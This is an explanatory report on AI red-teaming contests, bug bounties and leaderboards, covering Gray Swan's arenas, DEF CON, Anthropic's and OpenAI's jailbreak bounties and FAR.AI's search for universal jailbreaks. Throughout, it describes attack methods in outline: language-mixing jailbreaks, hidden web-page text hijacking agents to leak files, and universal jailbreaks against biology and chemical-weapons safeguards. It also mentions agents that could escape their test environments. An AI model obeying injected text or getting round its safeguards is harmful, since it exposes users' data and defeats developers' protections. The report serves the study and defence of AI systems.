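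Gray Swan shared the data more cautiously this time. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on freely downloadable ones, while the British and American institutes received everything. The public got 95 attacks on a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, none of which worked on any closed model. A developer with the complete data would have had working attacks on its competitors' products, because the 44 attacks in the researchers' test set that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

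### Contests that judge written reports

Organisers can also ask for fewer results and look at each one more closely. The generative red-team events at DEF CON have used both approaches. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people took turns at laptops to attack models from eight companies and collect points. A year later, the organisers asked for written reports about a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

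Contestants started with OLMo's model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The card might state, for example, that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer wouldn't contradict that claim, so contestants had to show that the model failed more often than the card implied, or in a way the card left out.

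The winner of the grand prize for best single submission described the experience in an article for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The winner began with an ordinary jailbreak that mixed languages to get past the safeguards. After the judges suggested improvements, the winner added some statistics and earned a first bounty. On the second day, the organisers introduced a higher tier for more substantial flaws, which needed hundreds of samples. They also restricted entries to English because the judges had struggled to assess answers in Japanese and Korean.

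The winner did not understand what the organisers meant by a flaw, and asked one of them. The winner then switched from attacking the model to looking for gaps in its model card, which did not mention legal advice. When asked to summarise a nonexistent Nevada bill on AI sanitation, OLMo made up a bill number and the contents. Eight prompts of this kind worked with high probability. The judges replied that the report had great potential but needed 20 different prompts, so the winner wrote 12 more.

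The Allen Institute then added a warning to its model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice, which should not replace a qualified person's advice. The winner needed little skill at jailbreaking and already knew that language models make things up. The hard part was finding a use in which this would hurt someone and then collecting enough evidence to establish the pattern. In a contest that counts breaks, the same contestant would have had little reason to continue after the first made-up bill.

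In August 2025, OpenAI ran a contest of this type with much more prize money. It offered $500,000 on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model it had just released for anyone to download. Entrants could submit up to five flaws, each with an explanation and the material others would need to reproduce it. Experts from OpenAI and other organisations judged the entries on qualities such as severity and novelty. Because contestants could run the model on their own computers, they could automate their search, which Gray Swan had forbidden in its challenge.

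Judging reports takes far more work per entry than counting breaks. At DEF CON, the judges read drafts, asked for more evidence and read the new versions, which would be impossible with tens of thousands of submissions. The judging is also more subjective, since two experts can reasonably disagree about which of two flaws is worse. A contest that counts breaks gives quick feedback and suits people who like to try things hundreds of times. People who write reports may wait days for a verdict, but they end up with a report that a stranger can assess.

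### From chatbots to agents

In HackAPrompt, contestants had to make a model print a phrase. In the spring 2025 challenge, they had to make agents misuse their tools, but could often do it by chatting with them. In the contest with hidden attacks, they had to plant text inside somebody else's task and leave no trace of the attack in the reply.

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena and opened IPI Black, a contest on indirect prompt injection with new scenarios every week until November 2. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. In *Latest News*, Gray Swan advertised the "largest-ever prize pool". It was the largest for the company's own contests, but OpenAI's Kaggle challenge had offered more.

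Agents also make the contests riskier to run. A misbehaving chatbot produces bad text, but an agent with tools could conceivably escape its test environment. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the company works with outsiders to attack its own environments and see whether anything can escape, and that it monitors the agents during contests. A human contestant has to stay in charge of each agent. If a contestant ignores an agent's misbehavior, Gray Swan bars them from the current contest and future ones.

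Fredrikson thinks these changes have shrunk the pool of able and willing people, though he still sees room for newcomers. The Melbourne lawyer's talent for persuading chatbots to break their rules still helps, but contestants now also have to understand how an agent takes in web pages, files and images, and where an attacker could plausibly hide something.

The turnout figures only partly support Fredrikson's view. Participation fell from almost 2,000 in the spring of 2025 to 464 in the contest with hidden attacks, as one would expect if the harder work put people off. But that contest also offered less than a quarter as much prize money, which could explain much of the drop. In November 2026, a month after Fredrikson's interview, Gray Swan held a 12-day contest called Hazard Hunt. It reports 4,508 red-teamers and 157,308 breaks, apparently for this contest alone. If so, plenty of people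 are still willing to try. Only 1,179 of them scored a break, however, so the shortage may be mainly one of skill.

Gray Swan's figures for its whole community are harder to interpret. Fredrikson told Kahn that the Discord server still had about 15,000 members, but that if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep them interested, "it definitely would be shrinking." *Test Safety at Scale*, which Gray Swan aims at potential clients, puts the community at more than 23,000. That figure may include everyone who ever registered on the Arena, whether or not they joined the Discord server. Even the Hazard Hunt turnout would be less than a third of the Discord figure and about a fifth of the larger one.

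## How bug bounties for AI models work

A bug bounty can stay open for years, unlike a competition, which ends on a set date. Software companies ran bounties long before chatbots existed, to give outsiders a reason to report flaws instead of exploiting them. OpenAI launched one in April 2023 and at first paid up to $20,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. The program did not cover jailbreaks. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI explained that model-safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and it sent anyone who found one to a separate form.

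When ordinary software has a flaw, an engineer can usually find the faulty code, correct it and confirm that the attack no longer works. Jailbreaks are harder to fix because a language model has no faulty line of code to correct. Its developer can train it to refuse one jailbreak, but a reworded version may still work, and a filter strict enough to stop every version may also block harmless questions. A company that paid for jailbreaks one at a time could spend a lot without learning how many remained.

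Anthropic avoided part of this problem in August 2024 by offering a new reward only for universal jailbreaks, since each one exposes a weakness in the safeguards as a whole. The company was already paying invited researchers for safety problems in its released models, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, although Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

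### Three kinds of bounty

Security bounties pay for ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's chats. Public safety bounties pay for ways an attacker could make an AI product do real harm, such as getting an agent to leak its user's files. Private jailbreak bounties pay accepted applicants for universal jailbreaks, currently mostly in biology. OpenAI runs all three kinds, and Anthropic runs a security bounty and a private jailbreak bounty.

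| Program | Kind | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security | Software flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account bans | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Private jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks on a set of biology questions | $50,000 |
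| Anthropic's public bounty | Security | Flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code | Depends on the flaw |
| Anthropic's model-safety bounty | Private jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks on a set of biology questions | $35,000 |

The largest rewards are for finding security flaws, where a talent for jailbreaking hardly helps. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the security rewards that OpenAI announced in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT normally earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and only an exceptional one can earn $100,000, a maximum that dates from 2025. The new money went mainly to less spectacular findings, since OpenAI raised the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average. This increase matters more than the record payout to someone hoping for a regular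 income.

Safety flaws earn less. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google pays most for flaws that let an attacker get an AI system to take a harmful action or leak sensitive data, and nothing for jailbreaks. It also pays more for a flaw in its search engine than for one in a minor product.

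How much a jailbreak earns depends heavily on which program its finder is allowed to send it to. A universal jailbreak on biology could earn a researcher in OpenAI's private program $50,000, while someone outside that program who sent it to the Safety Bug Bounty would probably get nothing.

### From application to payment

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text on a web page can make one of OpenAI's agents send its user's private files to a stranger. The natural place to report this is the Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened to the public on March 25, 2026. The researcher can apply through the program's page without an invitation.

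Public bounties are easy to join, but participants must follow rules. Anthropic runs its public bounty on HackerOne. Its rules of May 7, 2026 require researchers to open test accounts with a HackerOne email address and label their traffic with their HackerOne handle, which helps Anthropic's staff investigate reports. Researchers must stop once they have proved a flaw exists, and they may not attack other people's accounts or keep any data they come across. In return, Anthropic offers safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith.

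Staff then check the report against the scope, the list of systems and kinds of flaw the bounty pays for. The hijacked agent qualifies because OpenAI's list includes attacks in which someone else's text takes over a user's agent. The list also covers agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and replies that reveal proprietary information about how a model reasons. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to be rude or to repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine.

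A flaw outside these categories can still earn a reward if it leads directly to user harm and OpenAI can take discrete steps to fix it. OpenAI's 2023 complaint has thus become a criterion that researchers can try to meet. A report on such a flaw is more likely to earn a reward if it names the harm and proposes a fix.

Filing in the wrong OpenAI program does little harm, because staff can move reports between the safety and security bounties. Missing a detail in a program's rules can matter more. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic warned that it was already redesigning the part of Claude Code, its programming agent, that asks the user for permission to run commands. It still accepted reports of ways around this step but expected to close many as duplicates, so a researcher who missed the notice could have spent a week on a real flaw and earned nothing.

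Staff then try to reproduce the attack. OpenAI pays for a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time, so staff need only a few attempts to check a report. Five attempts in a row will all fail only about 3% of the time if the attack has a 50% success rate, but 77% of the time if the rate is 5%. After five failures, staff may reasonably conclude that the researcher was mistaken. A researcher should therefore run the attack perhaps 20 times before reporting it and state how many attempts succeeded.

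*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the threshold far too high, because a flaw can do great damage even if it rarely works. This argument is a good one for hijacked agents, since a criminal who plants an attack where 10,000 agents will read it gets 100 victims from a success rate of 1%. But OpenAI would need many more runs to confirm such an attack, and still more to check that a fix had worked. According to the same post, the program's detailed rules do allow unreliable attacks with a high impact if the researcher can prove that the result wasn't a fluke. A lower threshold for the most harmful attacks would probably be worth the extra checking.

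Triage means sorting reports into valid, invalid, duplicate and urgent. When several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first whose report its staff can reproduce. It also pays only one bounty for flaws that share an underlying cause. In Gray Swan's contest on hidden attacks, one person's 63 near-identical attacks scored in 21 scenarios, but a bounty with Anthropic's rule might well pay for them only once. Bounty hunters therefore do better to look for a different weakness than to keep exploiting the same one.

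Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. It sets no deadline for a decision and promises only its "best efforts" to finish promptly, so researchers can't count on being paid by a certain date.

### Rating severity

Security teams are used to rating software flaws, but the AI industry has no agreed way to rate jailbreaks. After the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak in June 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on the scale. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

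Raters score a jailbreak on four qualities. Capability gain is how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have, and breadth is the number of different tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. The scores add up to a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

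Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A researcher who wants a high rating should therefore compare the model's output with what free tools can do, since an alarming transcript isn't enough to earn one.

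The scale would be an odd basis for payment. A method that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0 for discoverability because few attackers will have it. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but a company that paid by the total score would pay less for a difficult discovery than for an easy one with the same effects, and less for one its finder had kept confidential. Anthropic proposed the scale to help developers and governments discuss risk, and hasn't said it will use it to set rewards.

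### What researchers receive

OpenAI starts with a base payment for a security flaw and multiplies it if the report is good. A reliable demonstration of the attack helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could use it. Since November 2026, OpenAI has also run a five-tier loyalty program that gives bigger bonuses to researchers on higher tiers. Short campaigns with their own bonus money reward people who test newly launched features.

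OpenAI applied the new rates to reports still waiting for a decision and promised to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. This was generous and sensible, because researchers who expect a rise might otherwise hold back their reports until it comes.

Small rewards are common even where the advertised maximum is large. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it only to describe a risk in its documentation. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* found that OpenAI's safety program had rewarded just six flaws, although its listing gave a start date of July 2025, months before the public launch. The average payout over the latest three months was $250, the minimum, so the program is not a dependable source of income. The post suggests that OpenAI's products may be fairly robust, that few people may know about the program, or that OpenAI may be interpreting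 its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI publishes no list of accepted and rejected reports, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Researchers also want credit, and Anthropic will name them, with their permission, when it discloses a flaw they found. Until Anthropic gives written confirmation, they may not even reveal that the flaw exists, but they may still report similar flaws to other companies.

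### Anthropic's private rounds

In August 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks and invited applications from experienced AI security researchers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. The target was an unreleased set of input and output filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these filters on examples generated from a written list of what to allow and what to block, so that they allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but block one for mustard gas.

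Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first test, in which participants could use any technique to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to all ten with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and took too much compute to run. The test measured neither problem, so its result makes the safeguards look somewhat better than they were.

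After the public challenge described below, Anthropic returned to closed rounds. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The round started with participants from the 2024 program and also took new applications. It closed on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new program to test the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. An early invitation was therefore worth more than the reward in any single round, because people accepted in 2024 could take part in at least three.

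By 2026 the top reward had risen to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Participants must still apply or be invited, show relevant experience and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The questions now concern biology, whereas the 2024 announcement covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

In about July 2026, Anthropic launched a separate HackerOne program where researchers can submit possible cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. The announcement doesn't mention payment. Researchers can send any other jailbreak to a dedicated email address, also without a promised reward. The public bounty of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and made-up facts.

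### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic opened its safeguards to public testing once, from February 3 to 10, 2025. Participants had to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic offered no prize money at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels by any means, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

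Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. It also reports that 339 people passed the first question, so the participant count may leave out those who tried it and failed. The safeguards held for five days, and four participants passed every level in the two days after that.

HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists four paid teams, though only one had more than one member. That team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, won $20,000 with the only jailbreak that Anthropic judged truly universal. Valen Tagliabue won $10,000 for being the first to pass all eight levels. Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was borderline universal, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and for parts of the answer to the last one. Andres Aldana passed every level too, but without a universal method.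 Anthropic had not promised Senft-Grupp or Aldana any money but paid them as well, which brought the total to $55,000.

A copy of Claude decided who advanced by comparing each answer with one from a model without safeguards and checking whether enough of the details matched. Sometimes it refused to grade an answer because the material was dangerous. This happened with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the judge had worked properly, and it regraded the answers of two people who had failed only the last level. Pliny's complaint about faulty judging, which seems to refer to this challenge, therefore had some basis, though such errors were rare and most people got past them by resubmitting.

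The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants found out at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be poisoner would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the safeguards unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering the filters and blocked their methods. The four successes show that determined people could get past the safeguards under favorable conditions, but they are weaker evidence about what a criminal could have done with the public version of Claude.

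The challenge was better for the winners' careers than a private round because Anthropic published their names and what each had achieved, so an employer can quickly check a winner's claims.

### OpenAI's Bio Bounty

OpenAI's private program began as a series of short campaigns. The round that opened on April 23, 2026, targeted GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required researchers to find one prompt that would get the model to answer all of OpenAI's five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

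OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent on July 9 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, leaving GPT-5.6 as the target. OpenAI tells its accepted researchers about later changes in scope, so outsiders may not know which model is the current target.

The short application asks for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience, and applicants must already have a ChatGPT account. OpenAI accepts people on a rolling basis, and those who applied to the April round didn't have to apply again. OpenAI also invites biology red-teamers from a list of people it already trusts. The nondisclosure agreement in the April round covered every prompt, reply, finding and message, so participants could not publish even their failed attempts.

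### When an attempt is worth the cost

Suppose that an attempt costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p* and pays a reward *R* only if it succeeds. The average profit is

*p* × *R* − *C*,

so the attempt is worth making for the money only if *p* is greater than *C* / *R*. If an attempt costs $14,000 and success pays $50,000, the chance of success must exceed 28%. Under the old reward of $25,000 it had to exceed 56%.

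*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a search for universal jailbreaks in four leading models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into their components, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one this way.

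This makes $14,000 a lower bound. If the true cost is $30,000, the chance of success must exceed 60% for the attempt to be profitable, and if it is more than $50,000, the attempt loses money even when success is certain. The estimate also assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so someone starting from nothing would presumably have to pay to build one. FAR.AI warns that its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are not market prices.

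OpenAI's standard is also stricter than FAR.AI's. A jailbreak that works on four out of five questions passes FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters but would not earn OpenAI's full reward. FAR.AI found nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone who spends $14,000 on the same kind of search has little reason to expect a 28% chance of success.

Paying only for the first success lowers the expected reward further. If a researcher who finds a jailbreak has a 50% chance of being too late, the expected reward halves. Under the April terms, it would then have been at most $12,500, so an attempt costing $14,000 would not have been worthwhile even for a researcher certain to find a jailbreak. The July announcement doesn't repeat the first-success rule. If OpenAI has dropped it, that may have improved the incentive as much as the higher reward did.

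Partial awards help a little. If a researcher also has a 20% chance of earning $10,000 for a finding that falls short of a universal jailbreak, expected income rises by $2,000 and the required chance of full success falls from 28% to 24%. But OpenAI makes these awards at its own discretion, so a cautious researcher would leave them out of the calculation.

Finding a jailbreak may cost a skilled person much less than an automated search would. FAR.AI found that for some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. People who work by hand mainly spend time. Someone who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere and has a 10% chance of winning $50,000 should stop after 100 hours, when the lost pay equals the expected prize of $5,000. Few people can estimate their chances that well, and those who overestimate them will work too long.

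Results so far suggest that most participants earn little. Anthropic's public challenge paid $55,000, or just under $15 for each hour participants spent, and about 99% of them received nothing. Participants in the first private test spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Many people had other reasons to take part, such as curiosity or the hope of another invitation, and may accept earning little or nothing.

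Rewards of this size make sense only for models that are hard to break, because a company that offered $50,000 per jailbreak for an easily broken model would soon have to withdraw the offer. FAR.AI found that $58 was enough to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested.

### AI-generated reports

Anyone can now ask a language model to search code for flaws and write a convincing report. This takes almost no effort, but a person may need an hour to find out that the report is wrong. Suppose a bounty program receives 200 reports a month, 50 of them valid, and each takes an hour to check. The staff then spend four hours of checking for every valid report. If automated tools add 1,800 worthless reports a month, that rises to 40 hours.

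Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that on October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google blamed a large rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in early 2027. Meanwhile, it directs researchers to its other bounties and to a program that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects.

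GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, made a less drastic change in July when it split its bounty into a public and a private program (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). GitHub's and Google's bounties are both for software, so neither change closed a bounty for jailbreaks. The changes still matter to aspiring AI red-teamers, because software bounties are one place where an outsider can build a record of accepted reports.

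AI developers have the same problem with their own security bounties. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of every flaw and may close false or merely theoretical reports that come from AI or automated scanners. It doesn't forbid using AI, and researchers who check the output and prove that the flaw is real can still be paid. OpenAI rewards good reports with its multiplier, but it also has a project, Defense Factory, in which engineers use its models to find and reproduce flaws. As such projects improve, the company will probably already know about more of the flaws that outsiders report.

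Choosing participants by their past work saves the most staff time but also does the most harm to newcomers. A company can safely invite people who have many valid reports or a high reputation score on a bounty platform, but beginners can't get either unless a program accepts them. Loyalty bonuses add to this disadvantage because an established researcher then earns more than a newcomer for the same flaw.

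The private jailbreak bounties were selective from the start, so AI-generated reports don't explain why they restrict entry. Anthropic said in 2024 that a small group would allow it to give participants timely feedback, and that it planned to open the program more widely. Two years later, applicants still needed to show experience. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests a trial environment with no sensitive information, where unknown applicants could attack a model and explain their strategy, perhaps with an AI doing the first round of grading. This would let a company judge people by their work instead of their affiliation, though the company would need to guard against applicants who have an AI write the explanation.

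## How leaderboards are calculated and what they measure

Companies that choose testers by their past work have to compare thousands of strangers, and a leaderboard lets them do so quickly. Most organisers count successful attacks, reward speed or calculate a rating that adjusts for the difficulty of the target. Depending on the method, a high rank can come from skill, but also from free time, a convenient time zone or good software.

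### Counting breaks

Counting breaks is the simplest method and the easiest for contestants to understand. Its main weakness is that it rewards time spent. Suppose a persistent contestant makes 5,000 attempts with a 3% success rate, while a skilled one makes 500 attempts with a 20% success rate. The persistent contestant gets 150 breaks and the skilled one gets 100. At two minutes per attempt, the persistent contestant has worked for about 167 hours and the skilled one for about 17. Few people with a job and children have 167 hours to spare in a month, though a student on holiday might.

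Gray Swan limited this effect in its spring 2025 challenge by counting only one break per scenario on each model, but persistence still helped. Someone who succeeds on 3% of attempts has a 95% chance of breaking a given target within 100 attempts, compared with 89% for someone who succeeds on 20% but gives up after ten.

The limit also capped scores. The top five contestants all finished with 924 breaks, the maximum for 44 scenarios on 21 models. There were 22 models, but OpenAI's o3 joined late, so the five had probably broken everything that counted. The contest averaged about 29 attempts per break. At that rate, 924 breaks would have taken almost 27,000 attempts, or about 900 a day for a month. The leaders were presumably much more efficient than average, but their totals don't show by how much.

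Time matters even more when points accumulate from one contest to the next. Under the 2025 rules of Gray Swan's weekly series, *Proving Ground*, each break earned 10 points towards a global leaderboard. Gray Swan also rewarded people for taking part week after week, even if their attempts failed.

One remedy is to count failed attempts too. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which teams tried to extract secrets from models that other teams had defended. The best attackers were those who extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts. Of the 163 teams that registered, 35 broke at least one defense.

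A success rate is unreliable when it comes from few attempts. If the true rate is *p* and someone makes *n* independent attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

For 20 successes in 100 attempts, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be between 12% and 28%. A rival with 15 successes in 100 attempts might well be the better attacker. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts. The real uncertainty is usually larger than this calculation gives, because people reuse their attacks, so the attempts are not independent.

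Exploring also lowers a contestant's success rate. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft interviewed a contestant known as Clovis Mint for Gray Swan. Mint had spent several hours failing to break one model, then started again with a different approach and succeeded in ten minutes. Those failures lowered his success rate, but giving up or choosing an easier model would have been worse for the developer.

Contestants can also protect their rate by submitting selectively. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a contest on hidden attacks in which contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to send it to the judges. A cautious contestant could discard every doubtful attempt and have an excellent rate per submission.

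GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, gave everyone at its live event the same amount of time. It planned 25-minute sessions in which groups of 20 to 30 people attacked one model before moving on to the next, so that each person faced every model. It ranked participants by completed tasks and used success rates only to break ties. Equal time makes task counts much more meaningful, although 25-minute sessions favor people who think quickly over those who need longer.

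### Ranking by speed

In its spring 2025 challenge, Gray Swan used speed to break ties and paid bonuses for being first. Speed has some value to a developer that needs results before a release date, but in a contest it depends partly on when participants start playing.

Bozdemir and colleagues studied ai_gon3_rogu3, the ten-day contest run by HackerOne and Hack The Box. The median time to a first solution was 13.6 hours from the start of the contest, but only about 19 minutes (0.32 hours) from the moment a contestant first opened a challenge. Only 40 of the 217 active contestants solved something in the contest's first hour, but 158 did so within an hour of opening their first challenge. Most of the delay came before contestants opened a challenge and had nothing to do with skill. Time zones can cause such delays. When Gray Swan opened its spring 2025 challenge at 1 p.m. on the US East Coast,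 it was 5 a.m. in Melbourne, home of the first Arena's top performer.

Starting a separate clock for each contestant would be fairer to people in inconvenient time zones. It would also make cheating easier, because a friend who had already opened the challenge could describe it before the contestant started the clock.

Racing also changes how contestants work. Wyatt Walls, another leading contestant in Croft's article, said that the competition was a race and that his prompts were "not best practice", though they were good enough to fool a leading model. A contestant in a hurry has no reason to find out why an attack works or to make it reliable.

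For its side contest at DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered prizes for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges, and deliberately ignored speed. This was sensible, since prizes for speed might have gone to whoever found the contest link first. But a panel's preferences are harder to predict than a ranking by time, and judging would be slow with thousands of entries.

### Ratings that allow for difficulty

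A break on a robust model should count for more than one on a model that almost anyone can fool. A simple way to do this is to award more points when fewer people succeed. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a contest in which each combination of scenario, model and defense was a separate level. Teams earned bonus points for solving levels that few others solved and for being among the first to solve a level. Counting solvers is a crude measure of difficulty, since a level may have few solvers only because few teams tried it.

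*RedTeam Arena*, the LMSYS jailbreaking game, uses a more careful method. In its first game, Bad Words, players try to get a model to say particular words. LMSYS treats every round as a match between the player on one side and a model and a prompt on the other. It calculates the player's chance of winning as

*e*^player / (*e*^player + *e*^(model + prompt)).

"Player" is the player's rating, which rises with skill. "Model" is the model's resistance to persuasion, and "prompt" is the difficulty of the task set for that round. The constant *e* is about 2.718. Raising it to the power of each side's strength gives a positive number, even when a rating is negative. The formula then gives the player's share of the total.

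A player rated 1.0 who faces a model rated 0.5 and a prompt rated 0.3 is up against a combined rating of 0.8. Since *e*^1.0 is about 2.72 and *e*^0.8 about 2.23, the player's chance of winning is 2.72 / (2.72 + 2.23), or about 55%. If the model were rated 1.5, the chance would fall to 31%. The chance depends only on the difference between the two sides, so adding one to both the player's rating and the model's would leave it unchanged.

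After each round, the system raises the player's rating for a win or lowers it for a loss, in proportion to the difference between the result and its prediction. It moves the ratings of the model and the prompt in the opposite direction. For example, if the system multiplies the difference by 0.1, a win at 55% odds adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.55), or 0.045, to the player's rating, and a loss at the same odds subtracts 0.055. A win at 10% odds adds 0.09, and a win at 90% odds adds only 0.01. LMSYS defines a result of 1 as a round that the player "won (or forfeited)", which is surely a slip, since forfeiting would then raise a player's rating.

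This method extends Elo, the rating system best known from chess. Ordinary Elo would treat every pairing of a model and a prompt as a separate opponent with its own rating. With 20 models and 500 prompts, that makes 10,000 ratings to estimate, most of them from few matches. Rating models and prompts separately requires only 520 ratings and shows whether players are losing because the model is robust or because the task is hard.

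Ratings have a big advantage over counts because extra hours don't raise a rating by themselves. If a player wins 55% of rounds when the predicted chance of winning each is 55%, they gain 0.045 per win and lose 0.055 per loss, so on average their rating stays the same however long they play. The game also chooses the model and prompt for each round, so players can't raise their rating by picking the weakest opponent.

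The formula assumes that the difficulties of the model and the prompt add up. If a model resisted insults but readily produced profanity, one rating for the model and one for each prompt would predict results badly. Players also have specialities, which a single rating doesn't show. The rating shifts with recent results, so someone can stop after a lucky streak and look better than they are. A high rating in Bad Words is evidence of skill at making models say bad words, which is a small part of red-teaming. LMSYS designed the game for fun and practice, and regards an easily persuaded model as "more controllable" rather than worse.

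Applying such a rating to a contest like Gray Swan's would be difficult. Contestants choose their own targets and learn as they go, so the same model may be harder to break in the first week than in the last. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that o3's attack success rate may look too high because o3 was added late in the competition, after contestants had had weeks to develop attacks on the other models.

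### A few people produce most of the results

In the contest on hidden attacks, the 50 most prolific of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the 8,648 breaks, or roughly 152 each. The other 414 averaged two or three.

The top 50 participants in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* were ahead mainly because they made about 60 times as many attempts each as everyone else, roughly 4,800 compared with about 80. They made about 88% of all attempts, and both groups succeeded about 3.2% of the time. The paper instead attributes the unequal results to a small number of skilled participants.

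The leaders may still have been more skilled. They may have spent more of their time on the most robust models, and beginners may have stopped after a few easy successes. The 88% is also rounded, and the people with the most attempts may not be exactly those with the most breaks. Still, a place in the top 50 is better evidence of persistence than of an unusually high success rate. Persistence is useful in a job that consists largely of failed attempts.

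The concentration also makes the contest's averages less certain than they appear. The researchers report a success rate of 4.82% against agents that use tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is so narrow that they seem to have treated every attempt as independent. If 50 people wrote most of the attacks, the absence of a few of them could have changed the rate by much more than the interval suggests.

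Results in ai_gon3_rogu3 were distributed very differently. Bozdemir and colleagues counted people as active if they solved at least one of the 11 challenges, so the 287 inactive registrants include anyone who tried and failed. The median active contestant solved ten challenges, and 72 people, a third of those active, solved all 11 and tied for the highest possible score.

The last challenge separated people more clearly than the total did. All 124 people who solved at least ten challenges tried it, and 73 succeeded. Of the 93 who solved fewer than ten, 46 tried it and one succeeded. The researchers conclude that basic skills are common but few people can carry out a multi-step attack.

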